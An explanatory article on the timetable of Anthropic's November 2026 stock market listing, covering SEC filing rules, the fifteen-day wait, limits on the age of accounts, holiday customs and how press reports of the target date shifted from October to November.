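# The timetable of Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing

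## The steps and legal deadlines before a US listing

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence and sells access to it, mainly through its Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 as part of an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

The Securities Act of 1933 and the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fix only a few points in the timetable of an American IPO: how long the company's papers must be public before marketing starts, how old its accounts may be, and when a sale can first become final. Companies, banks and investors settle the rest by custom. The SEC is the federal agency that reviews what a company tells investors before it sells to them. It does not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration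 Statement* (2026) says so in a standard warning.

### From the first draft to the first trade

A company begins by choosing underwriters, the banks that organise the offering, buy the shares from the company and sell them to investors. It then works with them, its lawyers and its auditors to draft a registration statement, usually on the SEC's Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus that investors read. This usually takes a few months. The company then submits the draft confidentially to SEC staff, on a day it chooses. Anthropic did this on 1 June and announced it the same day, without giving a price or number of shares (Anthropic, 2026).

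The announcement was brief because a company may not offer its shares until it has filed a registration statement. A confidential draft, which needs no signatures or fee, does not count as a filing. Until the company files publicly, it can publish only a limited notice under the SEC's Rule 135. After that, Rule 134 allows more detailed announcements.

Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read the draft and reply with a letter of comments, which might ask how the company counts its revenue or request a fuller explanation of a risk. The first letter usually takes about four weeks. The company answers each point and submits a revised draft, and later rounds tend to take a week or two each. The whole exchange usually takes two to four months, though a complicated company can need longer. These times are customary. In the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures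 Expanded* (2017), the staff offer to consider "reasonable requests to expedite processing" but promise no date.

Outsiders cannot follow any of this as it happens. The SEC staff releases its letters and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, according to the agency's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of questions and answers for larger companies. Until then, newspapers have to ask people involved in the process how close a company is to listing, and the answers are partly guesses about how quickly the staff will finish.

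While the SEC staff reviews the company's documents, the company can start sounding out large investors, which lawyers call testing the waters. Congress gave smaller companies this right in 2012, in Section 5(d) of the Securities Act. Larger companies can't use that section, but Rule 163B, which the SEC adopted in 2019, gives every company much the same freedom. The meetings can take place before or after the public filing. The company may invite only qualified institutional buyers (in general, institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities) and institutional accredited investors, a somewhat wider group. Managers can present the business and ask investors what they think of it, but no one may accept money or binding orders. No rule sets the timing. A round of meetings commonly takes a week or two, some weeks before the formal marketing, and a very large offering may have more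 than one round.

When the staff has few comments left, the company files its registration statement publicly. This version must be complete, with signatures, signed audit reports, exhibits and the filing fee, and the company must publish its earlier drafts with it. The price is normally still missing, and Anthropic's filing of 26 October left both the number of shares and the price range blank. At least 15 days must pass between the public filing and the roadshow, when senior managers formally market the company in person and by video while the underwriters collect orders.

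The roadshow opens with an amended prospectus that gives a price range. Investors' orders at this stage are not binding, but the underwriters use them to estimate roughly how many shares the market would buy at each price. By custom, the roadshow usually lasts one to two weeks. Banks have an incentive to keep it short because a fall in the market on any of those days can spoil the offering. Early meetings help them do so because the biggest investors have already heard the presentation.

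The next step is for the SEC to declare the registration statement effective. Under Section 8(a) of the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but hardly any company wants that, because it would probably still be marketing the shares then. Companies therefore include a clause on the cover that delays effectiveness until the SEC chooses a date, and Anthropic's cover has this clause. Towards the end of the roadshow, the company and its underwriters ask the SEC staff to set a time, customarily about two business days ahead, and the staff usually picks the afternoon before trading is due to begin.

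The shares are priced within hours after the registration statement takes effect, which must happen first because no sale may become final without it. After the stock market closes, the company's directors and the underwriters agree on the final price and number of shares, and sign the contract under which the underwriters buy them. Overnight, the underwriters divide the shares among the investors who ordered them. The next morning, the exchange gathers buy and sell orders for the new stock and looks for a price at which it can match as many as possible. For a heavily ordered stock, this can last until around midday, well after the rest of the market has opened.

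The last step is the closing, when investors pay for the shares and receive them. SEC rules allow one business day to settle an ordinary stock market trade and two for an offering priced after 4.30 p.m. Someone who buys on the exchange on the first day of trading is therefore due the shares on the same date as the investors who bought from the underwriters the night before. Anthropic (2026) followed this pattern, with effectiveness and pricing on Wednesday 18 November, trading on Thursday and closing on Friday.

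### The fifteen-day rule

The required gap between the public filing and the roadshow comes from one of two legal sources, depending mainly on the company's revenue. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which Congress passed in April 2012, created a class of "emerging growth companies" and gave them a right to confidential review if they published their papers at least 21 days before the roadshow. Congress cut the 21 days to 15 in December 2015. A company falls outside the class if its revenue in the last financial year reached $1.235 billion. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, and it left the box for emerging growth companies unticked on its Form S-1.

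Anthropic therefore relied on the other source, a policy of the SEC's staff. In June 2017 the staff announced that from 10 July it would review confidential drafts from companies of any size. It set the same condition as the statute, which is that the company confirms in a cover letter that it will publish the registration statement and all its drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow. For a company like Anthropic, the 15-day rule is technically a promise made in exchange for confidential review, and the staff reserved the right to limit or end the arrangement. The promise is probably about as binding as a statute, because the same staff decide when the registration statement takes effect.

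Larger companies are treated slightly less favorably in two other respects. The JOBS Act protects the confidentiality of drafts only for emerging growth companies. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm whose lawyers are listed on the cover of Anthropic's Form S-1, advises companies that use the staff policy to consider requesting protection under a separate provision, Rule 83. The second difference, which affects the timetable more, concerns the accounts in the public filing. An emerging growth company may omit certain accounts if it reasonably believes that newer ones will have replaced them by the time of the offering. The staff will not process a larger company's public filing unless it contains every set of accounts required on the day it is filed.

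The SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2017) explains how to count the days. The company estimates when its roadshow will begin and makes its first public filing, along with its earlier drafts, at least 15 days before that date. These are calendar days; SEC staff specify business days when they mean them, as with the release of comment letters. A company that holds no roadshow counts back from the date its registration statement becomes effective. Later public amendments, including the one with the price range, do not restart the count.

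The SEC's rules define a roadshow as an offer that contains a presentation by one or more of the company's managers and discusses the company, its management or the shares. Taken literally, this covers many of the early meetings with large investors. A company would then have had to publish its registration documents 15 days before the first such meeting, although Congress had clearly meant to allow the meetings before any filing. The SEC staff therefore said it would not object if emerging growth companies did not treat these meetings as roadshows. A marketing meeting open to other kinds of investor still counts as one. The staff wrote this before Rule 163B existed, but the same reasoning applies to larger companies because that rule also allows meetings before a filing.

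A company must wait at least 15 days between its public filing and the start of its roadshow. Companies often wait longer, either to finish answering SEC comments or in the hope of a calmer market. Anthropic waited exactly 15 days, from its filing on Monday 26 October to the start of its roadshow on Tuesday 10 November.

The 15-day rule has been stable. The SEC's staff widened confidential review again in March 2025, but the change mostly benefited companies that are already public. The law firm Fried Frank (2025) noted that the IPO process, including the 15-day rule, stayed the same.

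### When accounts become too old

A company can also use a prospectus for only a limited time, because the accounts in it go out of date. Under Rule 3-12 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's code for financial statements (as reproduced by FindLaw), a company must add newer accounts if its latest balance sheet will be 135 days old or more on the day it expects its registration statement to take effect. The balance sheet can therefore be at most 134 days old, which is the figure lawyers and accountants use. The limit is five days shorter for established listed companies above a certain size. This shorter limit doesn't apply to a newcomer of any size, because it covers only companies with at least 12 months of public reporting.

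For accounts to 30 June 2026, the 134th day fell on 11 November, which was Veterans Day, a federal holiday. Under Rule 417, the subject of FindLaw's *Date of financial statements*, a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day. The June figures could therefore support an offering that became effective by Thursday 12 November 2026. The accounting firm Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented* and the law firm Cooley's *2026 Financial Staleness and Filing Guide* give the same date.

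Rule 3-12 lets a company use accounts to 30 September for longer than 134 days, to allow time for its full-year accounts to be audited. The company can use the third-quarter figures until 45 days after the year ends, but must use the audited accounts if they are ready sooner. Forty-five days after 31 December is Sunday 14 February 2027, and the Monday is Presidents' Day, a federal holiday, so the deadline is Tuesday 16 February 2027. Deloitte gives the same date.

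Auditors work to a stricter limit. Few underwriters would go ahead without a "comfort letter", in which the company's auditors state, among other things, that they know of no sign of certain adverse changes since the last accounts. Cooley points out that auditors can give this assurance for only 134 days, with no extension for holidays, and the note to Latham & Watkins' *Staleness Calculator for US Issuers* contains a similar warning. For September figures, this limit is several days shorter than the SEC's.

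| Latest accounts in the prospectus | Last day for effectiveness under SEC rules | Last day for the auditors' usual assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | 16 February 2027 | 11 February 2027 |

The age limit applies on the day of each filing and again when the registration statement takes effect. A company can therefore file publicly in late October with its June figures, close its September quarter while the 15 days run, and add the new figures by amendment before the sale. It cannot sell shares on the June figures after the deadline. When Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November, the June accounts were 141 days old, so the prospectus needed the September figures.

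The registration for an offering on June figures alone would have had to become effective by 12 November. With a one-week roadshow, marketing would have had to begin by 5 November, and the fifteen-day rule would have required a public filing by 21 October. The confidential review would have had to be nearly over by then. A few more weeks of staff comments can delay a listing by more than a few weeks, because a company that misses the deadline for effectiveness must also produce, check and explain another quarter's accounts.

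The rule is less strict for confidential drafts. Deloitte explains that a larger company may omit interim accounts from a draft if it reasonably believes it will not have to present them separately when it files publicly. A company that submits a draft in June and expects to file in the autumn can therefore leave out the March quarter, since half-year figures will have replaced it. A larger company's public filing must include all the required accounts, which are normally three years of audited income statements, two years of audited balance sheets, and unaudited accounts for the current year with the same months of the previous year for comparison.

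None of these dates moved in 2026, although in May the SEC proposed reforms to registered offerings. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the proposal includes limited changes to the age rules and would make the delaying clause on the cover automatic. The public could comment until 27 July. Any changes would come too late for a listing in November. Adoption before the end of the year could affect offerings as early as 2027, according to *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*, a summary by the law firm Maynard Nexsen.

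### The weeks the market avoids

Companies avoid listing in the week of Thanksgiving or between Christmas and New Year because investors are away, although no SEC rule prevents it. American stock exchanges close on Thanksgiving, which in 2026 fell on Thursday 26 November, and shut early on the Friday. Many fund managers leave by Wednesday. If a roadshow runs across the holiday, the company can meet almost no investors for several days, while the market can still move against it.

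The first days of trading are an even better reason for caution. Some investors sell a new stock immediately, while others want more shares than the underwriters allotted them, and the price settles more easily when many of both are trading. When few people are trading, a moderately large order can move the price a long way. The underwriters, who often buy shares in the market to steady a falling price, would also have few other buyers alongside them. These problems are greater for a very large offering, which needs orders from many institutions at the same time.

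The same problem lasts longer in late December, and the end of the financial year makes it worse. Fund managers whose results count from January to December have little reason to take on an unfamiliar stock in the last two weeks, because a bad start would hurt their annual figures and a good one would barely help. The first half of the month is more practical for a listing. DoorDash and Airbnb, two of the largest American listings of 2020, began trading on 9 and 10 December that year. Early January is quiet again, mainly because a company listing then would have to hold its roadshow over the holidays.

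For a company with September accounts, the customs and the age limit together leave less time than the 16 February deadline suggests. It can list between early November, when the new figures are likely to be ready, and the Friday before Thanksgiving, or perhaps on the following Monday or Tuesday if it accepts a tight schedule. It can try again in the first half of December. The last window runs from about mid-January to 11 February, when the auditors' assurance expires, and by then investors will be asking about the fourth quarter. A company that is still not ready has to wait for audited accounts for all of 2026, which for many companies means March.

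## How an October listing became a November one

For most of 2026 the press expected Anthropic to list in October, early enough to sell its shares on the basis of its June accounts. The planned date moved twice in September, first to the last days before the US midterm elections on 3 November, and then to an unspecified date in November. During these months Anthropic confirmed only its confidential submission of 1 June. The other dates came from anonymous sources with some knowledge of the plans, and most of them warned that the timing could change.

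### From a law firm to a confidential draft

On Tuesday 2 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare an IPO that could come as early as 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares for Possible 2026 IPO* (2025). The firm had worked on the listings of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft (Nusca, *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*, 2025). Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had not decided when or whether to go public, and a person familiar with the company told Fortune (2025) much the same. Hiring lawyers did not commit Anthropic to a listing, because a company that might want to list within a year has to start the paperwork early and can stop at any point before the sale.

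The technology news site The Information reported a more definite date on Thursday 26 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO*. Pau and Muppidi's *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter* cited people familiar with the matter who said that executives had discussed an IPO in the last three months of the year. By that evening in New York (27 March in universal time), Bloomberg had named October as the earliest month under consideration. Its unnamed sources, in Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026), also said that the company had held early talks with Wall Street banks about leading roles in the IPO.

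Most reports up to September said the listing could come "as soon as October." That was the earliest date that someone thought possible, and it allowed for any later month. Part of what later looked like a delay was the usual gap between the earliest possible date and a likely one.

Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement on Monday 1 June. It announced that this "gives us the option to go public" after the SEC finished its review, and that the offering would depend on market conditions, according to an Associated Press story on the website of the radio company Audacy. Anthropic named no month, though Rule 135 would have let it say when it expected to make the offering. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the debut could come as soon as the autumn and that Anthropic had raised $65 billion from private investors the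 week before. With this new money, the company could probably wait some weeks for a better date.

October was a realistic target for a draft submitted on 1 June, even if the SEC's review was fairly slow. A review of the usual two to four months would have ended between early August and early October. After the fifteen-day wait and a roadshow of one or two weeks, Anthropic could have listed at any time from late August to the end of October.

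The stock market looked like the larger risk at first. Technology shares fell in June, and on 23 June 24/7 Wall St.'s *Will the Tech Stock Rout Force Anthropic to Pull Its IPO?* (2026) argued that management could easily wait if shares kept falling into the autumn. It described the company's window as October or November, three months before the plan moved to November.

### Investor meetings and the August plan

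In June, Anthropic gave Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs the lead roles in the listing, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic will reportedly list days before the US midterm elections*. By mid-July, JPMorgan Chase was also a lead bank, and the banks were arranging meetings between Anthropic's executives and possible investors for the following weeks, according to a CNBC report cited in *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026). CNBC still gave October as the earliest date for the listing. An Anthropic spokesperson did not comment.

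These were "testing the waters" meetings. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, led briefings that summer. People familiar with the briefings told Bloomberg in August that they had avoided the subject of what the company was worth. That is normal for meetings held months before a company sets a price range, with at least one more quarter of results to come.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, gave up on a 2026 listing at about the same time. In March and June, Bloomberg had described the two companies as racing each other to the stock market. OpenAI had aimed for the autumn of 2026, and in June it disclosed that it too had submitted a confidential draft. Then worries about the stock market and its own growing losses led its executives to consider waiting until 2027, according to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*. By mid-July,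 Tolomia was reporting that OpenAI had postponed its listing to 2027.

This gave Anthropic much less reason to hurry. Two offerings of this size in one season would have competed for the same institutions' money, and the first would have had first claim on it. From July, Anthropic could expect to list first even if it waited until December. Nobody close to the company gave this as a reason for the later postponements, but it probably made them easier to accept.

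On 21 August, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic was preparing to file its prospectus publicly as soon as the end of the month, though they said details could change (*Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Before filing, Anthropic was to finalise a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow from banks, repay and borrow again. It had been seeking about $10 billion and now expected more.

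A public filing on Monday 31 August would have allowed marketing from 15 September and trading before the end of that month. Anthropic had not filed publicly by the end of August, and some of those involved then expected the prospectus in the week of Labor Day, Monday 7 September. A filing on Tuesday 8 September would have allowed a roadshow from 23 September and a first day of trading between about 1 and 8 October. The August plan was therefore several weeks earlier than an October listing required.

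### The first postponement: late October

On Friday 4 September, Echo Wang of Reuters reported that people familiar with the matter now expected Anthropic's prospectus in late September, rather than the following week, when two of them had previously expected it. They expected marketing to start in mid-October at the earliest and Anthropic to complete the listing days before the elections. Anthropic and the banks, which now included Citi, declined to comment. Gulf Times printed the full text the next day as *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026).

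The new dates fit the fifteen-day rule closely. A filing on Monday 28 September would have allowed a roadshow from Tuesday 13 October. Two weeks of marketing would have ended on 27 October, a week before the election. *报道：Anthropic将推迟至10月中旬上市，“史上最大IPO”还得再等等*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, said this left less time for the roadshow, pricing and other preparations. If the prospectus had slipped by another two weeks, the listing could not have taken place before the election.

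One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic wanted to finalise its credit facility, which had by then grown to $15 billion, and then meet research analysts, including those at the lending banks, before publishing its prospectus. Analysts at the underwriting banks forecast the revenue and profit of a company that is about to list, and large investors use those forecasts to decide what to pay for its shares. Companies usually leave a few weeks between these meetings and the public filing, but the source said Anthropic expected to need less time because the analysts already knew it well.

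Reuters did not explain why the loan had to come before the meetings. Banks often lend to a company partly in the hope of becoming one of its underwriters, and on 19 August Wallstreetcn ran a story under a headline about large banks competing to lend to Anthropic to win IPO business. If Anthropic was offering underwriting roles in exchange for loans, it could not choose which banks' analysts to invite until it had settled the loan.

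### The second postponement: November

The plan for a late October listing lasted two weeks. On Friday 18 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic now intended to go public in November. Chinese news sites picked up the story within hours. 东方财富网's one-line report, *Anthropic据悉将原定的IPO推迟至11月* (2026), is timestamped 5.31 a.m. on 19 September in Beijing, which was 5.31 p.m. on Friday in New York.

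According to a longer summary, IT之家's *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026), people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some of Anthropic's advisers thought a November date would give the company time to show its third-quarter figures as evidence of its competitive position. They added that the timing could still change. The summary says that many investors had expected an October listing. Another summary, 新浪网's *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI* (2026), says that October was Anthropic's own original plan. The Reuters report of 4 September suggests that both are true, since people familiar with the preparations were then still describing a listing before the vote.

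A November listing would in practice come after the election, because 1 November was a Sunday and Americans voted on Tuesday 3 November. No legal deadline had forced the change by 18 September. Anthropic could have filed publicly as late as Thursday 8 October, begun a short roadshow on Friday 23 October and started trading on Friday 30 October. Unless some preparations were running later than the reports suggested, the company chose November while October was still possible.

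Anthropic also planned a second round of investor meetings for the days after the Journal's report. Like the summer meetings, these were meant to gauge interest, according to IT之家. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly warned about the safety of AI, and this time some investors planned to ask how slower releases of new models would affect the company's finances or target valuation.

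| Date of report | First reported by | Prospectus | Roadshow | Debut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Financial Times | not given | not given | 2026 at the earliest |
| 26 March 2026 | The Information | not given | not given | fourth quarter at the earliest |
| 26 March 2026 (New York) | Bloomberg | not given | not given | October at the earliest |
| 1 June 2026 | Bloomberg | not given | not given | autumn at the earliest |
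| Mid-July 2026 | CNBC | not given | not given | October at the earliest |
| 21 August 2026 | Bloomberg | end of August at the earliest | not given | not given |
| 4 September 2026 | Reuters | late September (previously the week of 7 September) | mid-October at the earliest | days before 3 November |
| 18 September 2026 | Wall Street Journal | not given | not given | November |

### Why the dates moved

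The credit facility is the usual explanation for the first postponement. The Next Web called it "the gate" and wrote that the delay came from the order of the steps, with no sign of trouble in the market. 李 also linked the delay to the loan. Both were interpreting the Reuters story, and The Next Web said it had not independently confirmed any of the dates. Reuters's source said that the loan came before the analyst meetings, but Reuters did not report that the loan was late or had held up the prospectus.

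The inference is still reasonable. Bloomberg's sources had said two weeks earlier that Anthropic would finalise the loan before filing, and the amount had since risen by about half from the original target. Adding banks and money to a loan takes time, and the analyst meetings could not start until the loan was done. Anthropic also had a good reason to want it in place because, as The Next Web explains, a credit line arranged before a listing reassures new shareholders that the company will not soon have to raise money again.

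The loan explains a delay of two or three weeks. It explains much less of the move to November, because the Reuters timetable of 4 September had already allowed for that delay. The loan could have been delayed again, but the people who spoke to the Journal gave a different reason.

The third-quarter figures are the best-sourced reason for the second postponement, although the evidence is weaker than it appears in many retellings. The Journal's sources described what some advisers thought, but did not say that all the advisers agreed or that Anthropic's board had moved the date for this reason.

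Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was more than $11.5 billion, according to preliminary figures that Bloomberg reported. By the end of July its run rate, which projects a full year's revenue from a shorter period, had reached $65 billion. If sales had merely stayed at that level, third-quarter revenue would have been about $16 billion, some 40% more than in the second. An offering based on accounts to the end of June would not have included full accounts for the third quarter. Anthropic could have published an estimated range for that quarter in late October, as companies that list a few weeks after a quarter ends can do, but investors give less weight to a range than to a complete set of accounts.

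Competition gave the advisers another reason to want newer figures. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and 新浪网 links the wish to publish third-quarter results to that release. But the quarter ended on 30 September, so its revenue could reflect only a few weeks of competition from Astra. Strong results would have shown that Anthropic was growing fast when Astra arrived, and little about how it had performed since. The same article reports that Anthropic was considering a new model of its own before the IPO. A later listing would have left more time for that, though nobody appears to have given this as a reason for the delay.

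The age limit on accounts makes it harder to tell whether the advisers chose a later listing in order to include the September figures. The June figures were usable only until 12 November, little more than a week after the election, and any later date that month would have required the September ones. If something else had pushed the listing into the middle of the month, the company would have had to publish the same accounts, and its advisers could have presented them as an advantage of waiting. The Journal's sources may well have been right about the advisers' thinking, but the eventual prospectus cannot confirm it.

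Commentators have offered the elections as an explanation, but The Next Web observed on 6 September that nobody involved had called them a factor and that the date might be a coincidence. It also noted that artificial intelligence was an issue in the campaign and that AI companies and their backers were spending heavily on it, so a listing in the final week would have attracted political attention. But it said that listing before the vote would also have completed the sale before any result could change the outlook for regulation. The two postponements do not fit a consistent wish to avoid the elections. The first moved the roadshow into the last three weeks of the campaign, whereas under the August plan Anthropic would have been trading by early October. The second removed the overlap with the campaign, which the company may have welcomed without having planned it.

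People close to the deal denied that the argument over AI safety had moved the date. According to IT之家, the Journal's sources said Anthropic had settled on November before a former researcher at the company issued a public warning that set off a debate about whether AI was advancing too fast. Amodei joined that debate with a long essay calling for slower progress. The essay appeared on 12 September, according to 金融界's *2万亿美元估值，1000亿美元募资，Anthropic IPO推迟至11月* (2026), a summary that the site labels as AI-generated. If the researcher's warning came before the essay, Anthropic must have chosen November within about a week of the Reuters report, or before it, when Reuters' sources had not yet heard of the decision.

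The denial deserves some caution, since people selling shares in a company have an interest in saying that a public controversy about its products did not disturb the sale. But it fits the other evidence from that week. Anthropic invited early investors and partners to its headquarters on 17 September to see new products, and the talk at dinner afterwards was mostly about Amodei's warning. Many of the company's Silicon Valley investors said they were not worried about demand for the IPO. Its advisers argued that existing models would keep earning well even if new ones came more slowly. These investors and advisers also had a stake in the listing, but none of them was asking for more time.

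OpenAI's fundraising plans gave Anthropic a reason to list sooner. By September OpenAI had made clear that it would not list before 2027, but it was in early talks to raise more money privately, after taking in over $120 billion in its previous round. Some of Anthropic's investors feared that another round of that size, completed before Anthropic's listing, would weaken demand for Anthropic's shares. Waiting until November increased that risk, but the advisers who favoured the later date presumably thought the third-quarter figures were worth the added risk.

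Market conditions and the SEC's review remain possible causes, though no source close to the deal cited either for these delays. Calcalist, an Israeli financial newspaper, cautioned after the first postponement that the delay did not necessarily mean the market had worsened, since companies often adjust their schedules for regulatory reviews, financing and investor meetings. The SEC's review is harder to rule out than the market, at least until the SEC staff releases its letters to Anthropic, in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

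By the end of September, the published target was a month with no specific day. On 1 October, Wheatley (2026) reported a narrower target in *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*.

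## The October plan: marketing from 9 November, trading before Thanksgiving

On Thursday 1 October, Bloomberg reported a narrower target, citing people familiar with the matter. They said Anthropic could begin formal marketing as soon as the week of 9 November and go public as early as the middle of the month, so trading could start before Thanksgiving. They expected a listing by the end of 2026 in any case, but said talks were continuing and the schedule could change. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, also carried the story.

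The sources expected Anthropic to list in 2026 but were much less sure of the exact dates. Marketing might begin in the week of 9 November at the earliest, and shares could start trading before Thanksgiving only if it began then or very soon afterwards.

The week of 9 November was also the first full week after the midterm elections. Anthropic could in theory have started its roadshow on Wednesday 4 November, the morning after the vote, but investors might still have been following close counts. Waiting until the next Monday delayed the start by three working days.

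### How "as soon as" became a date

Within a day, news outlets in at least five countries were repeating Bloomberg's story, but not all of them kept its qualifications. The Dutch agency ANP was among the first, and Nieuws.nl carried its version as *Bloomberg: Anthropic mikt op beursgang voor Thanksgiving* (2026) at 8.35 p.m. Dutch time (2.35 p.m. in New York). It said that Anthropic would "possibly" list by mid-November and that a debut was expected before the end of the year in any case. It left out the week of 9 November and the warning that the dates could change.

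The German-language reports were more definite. On 2 October, *Anthropic Börsengang im November geplant* (2026), from the Austrian national news agency APA, reported that Anthropic wanted to promote its shares to investors from 9 November ("ab dem 9. November"), turning an earliest possible week into a starting day. It said trading "could" begin before Thanksgiving, but it too left out the warning about changes.

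The German financial agency dpa-AFX published *IPO/Kreise: Anthropic will im November an die Börse* (2026) on the same day. German agencies use the word "Kreise" (circles) to label news from unnamed insiders. The report's opening matches APA's word for word, and APA attributes the information to Bloomberg. The insiders were therefore almost certainly Bloomberg's, so the dpa-AFX report did not confirm the date independently.

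Wheatley's article described the plan in two ways. In the first paragraph, Wheatley wrote that Anthropic had "set a new target date of Nov. 9" for going public. In the second, the company hoped to begin marketing "by the week of Nov. 9", which made that week the latest start rather than the earliest. Wheatley also described Anthropic as determined to list before the end of the year "no matter what", while other outlets citing the same story reported only an expectation. Wheatley did note that the timetable was still under discussion.

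The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal published the most careful of these retellings, *Anthropic Eyes November IPO, Could Begin Marketing As Early As Nov 9*, which kept the earliest week and the warning. It was less reliable on the background, suggesting that a mid-November debut might be "sooner than previously expected". Most reports until September had named October as the earliest month, and the Wall Street Journal had already reported a move to November.

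| Outlet | Start of marketing | First day of trading | Listing in 2026 | Warning that dates could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nieuws.nl (ANP), 1 October | not given | possibly mid-November, could be before Thanksgiving | expected in any case | no |
| Wheatley, 1 October | "target date" of 9 November, then "by the week of" | before Thanksgiving | "no matter what" | yes |
| APA, 2 October | from 9 November | could be before Thanksgiving | intended | no |
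| Free Press Journal, 2 October | as early as the week of 9 November | as early as mid-November | expected | yes |

Reuters had also done its own reporting. On 28 September, according to Wheatley, it said it had seen Anthropic's prospectus and that the company would most likely wait until just after the midterms. In October it put the pricing in the week after the roadshow began, which on Bloomberg's dates meant the week of 16 November. The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Bloomberg had therefore all pointed to a listing after the election. At the start of October, however, Bloomberg was the only original source for the week of 9 November, and the other reports that gave that week all traced back to it.

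The copy of the prospectus that Reuters saw may have confused some readers about how far the process had got. Several outlets were quoting it by 1 October, and Wheatley called it a "filing", but Anthropic had not yet filed it publicly. A leaked copy does not start the fifteen-day wait before a roadshow.

By the end of the month, the earliest date for the listing had become the expected one. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Terms Remain Open Ahead of Expected Mid-November Debut* (2026) reported that the listing was expected in mid-November but that Anthropic had set no exact trading date. The roadshow, which Anthropic (2026) announced on Tuesday 10 November, began in the week that Bloomberg's sources had named, a day later than the date in the simplified versions.

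### The investor day of 14 October

Bloomberg reported in a second article on 1 October that Anthropic was planning an investor day before the IPO. According to Free Press Journal, the company planned to host prospective investors at its San Francisco headquarters on Wednesday 14 October.

This time Anthropic was therefore inviting institutions that might buy shares in the IPO, whereas on 17 September it had shown new products to early investors and partners. The guest list is not public, but before a public filing Anthropic could discuss the offering only with the kinds of large institutions that Rule 163B allows. Private individuals, even wealthy ones, could not attend as possible buyers.

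Anthropic had published neither a prospectus nor a price range by 14 October, so investors could not place orders at the investor day as they could at a roadshow. They could only question the managers and raise concerns.

If the investor day had counted as the start of the roadshow, Anthropic would have had to file publicly by 29 September, two days before Bloomberg reported the event. Anthropic could hold the event first and publish the prospectus later because the SEC staff tolerated early meetings with institutions.

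The date suited the timetable well. It fell nine days before Anthropic's last day to file publicly for a roadshow starting on 9 November. That left a little time to clarify parts of the prospectus in response to investors' questions, but hardly enough for large changes, which the SEC staff might have wanted to review. Many institutions could also hear the full presentation almost four weeks before the roadshow, which could then be shorter. Shortening the roadshow was the easiest way to fit the offering in before Thanksgiving.

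### Counting back from 9 November

None of these October reports gave a deadline for the prospectus, but the SEC's rules imply one. The dates in this part are calculated from those rules and market custom, and nobody close to Anthropic is known to have given them.

Fifteen days before Monday 9 November is Sunday 25 October. The SEC's filing system is closed at weekends, so a roadshow starting on 9 November needed a public filing by Friday 23 October. A start on Tuesday 10 November allowed a filing on Monday 26 October, the day Anthropic eventually chose. A start on Friday 13 November, the last weekday in "the week of 9 November", allowed a filing as late as Thursday 29 October.

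On 1 October Anthropic therefore had just over three weeks to get the prospectus ready for a Monday start. By then the SEC staff had had the draft for four months, the upper end of the usual range for a review. Three more weeks were probably enough, unless the staff had privately raised a difficult question.

The accounts made a much earlier start unattractive. The June figures could support a sale only until 12 November. An offering marketed from 9 November would have had to finish its roadshow in four days to rely on them, so in practice it needed the September figures. The SEC gives large listed companies 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their accounts, which for the September quarter meant Monday 9 November. That deadline did not apply to Anthropic, which was not yet listed, and many large companies report sooner. Still, the deadline suggests that a roadshow in the week of 9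 November was ambitious but realistic for a company that wanted to show investors complete third-quarter accounts from the first day.

There were 13 trading days from 9 November until Thanksgiving, the last three of them in Thanksgiving week. The count includes Wednesday 11 November, Veterans Day, when the SEC was closed but the stock exchanges were open. To be trading by Friday 20 November, the last trading day before Thanksgiving week, Anthropic had to price its shares by the evening of Thursday 19 November. That left nine working days for the roadshow, including the day of pricing.

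A five-day roadshow fitted into those nine working days with four to spare, but a ten-day roadshow did not fit. Starting trading on Tuesday 24 November, two days before Thanksgiving, would add two working days and make room for the longer roadshow.

| First day of trading | Length of roadshow | Latest start | Latest public filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 November | 5 working days | Friday 13 November | Thursday 29 October |
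| Friday 20 November | 10 working days | Friday 6 November | Thursday 22 October |
| Tuesday 24 November | 5 working days | Tuesday 17 November | Monday 2 November |
| Tuesday 24 November | 10 working days | Tuesday 10 November | Monday 26 October |

The pricing week Reuters reported in October falls in the middle of this range. Starting on Monday 9 November and pricing between Monday the 16th and Thursday the 19th meant a roadshow of six to nine working days. That is a normal length, but each extra day left less time before Thanksgiving to deal with problems.

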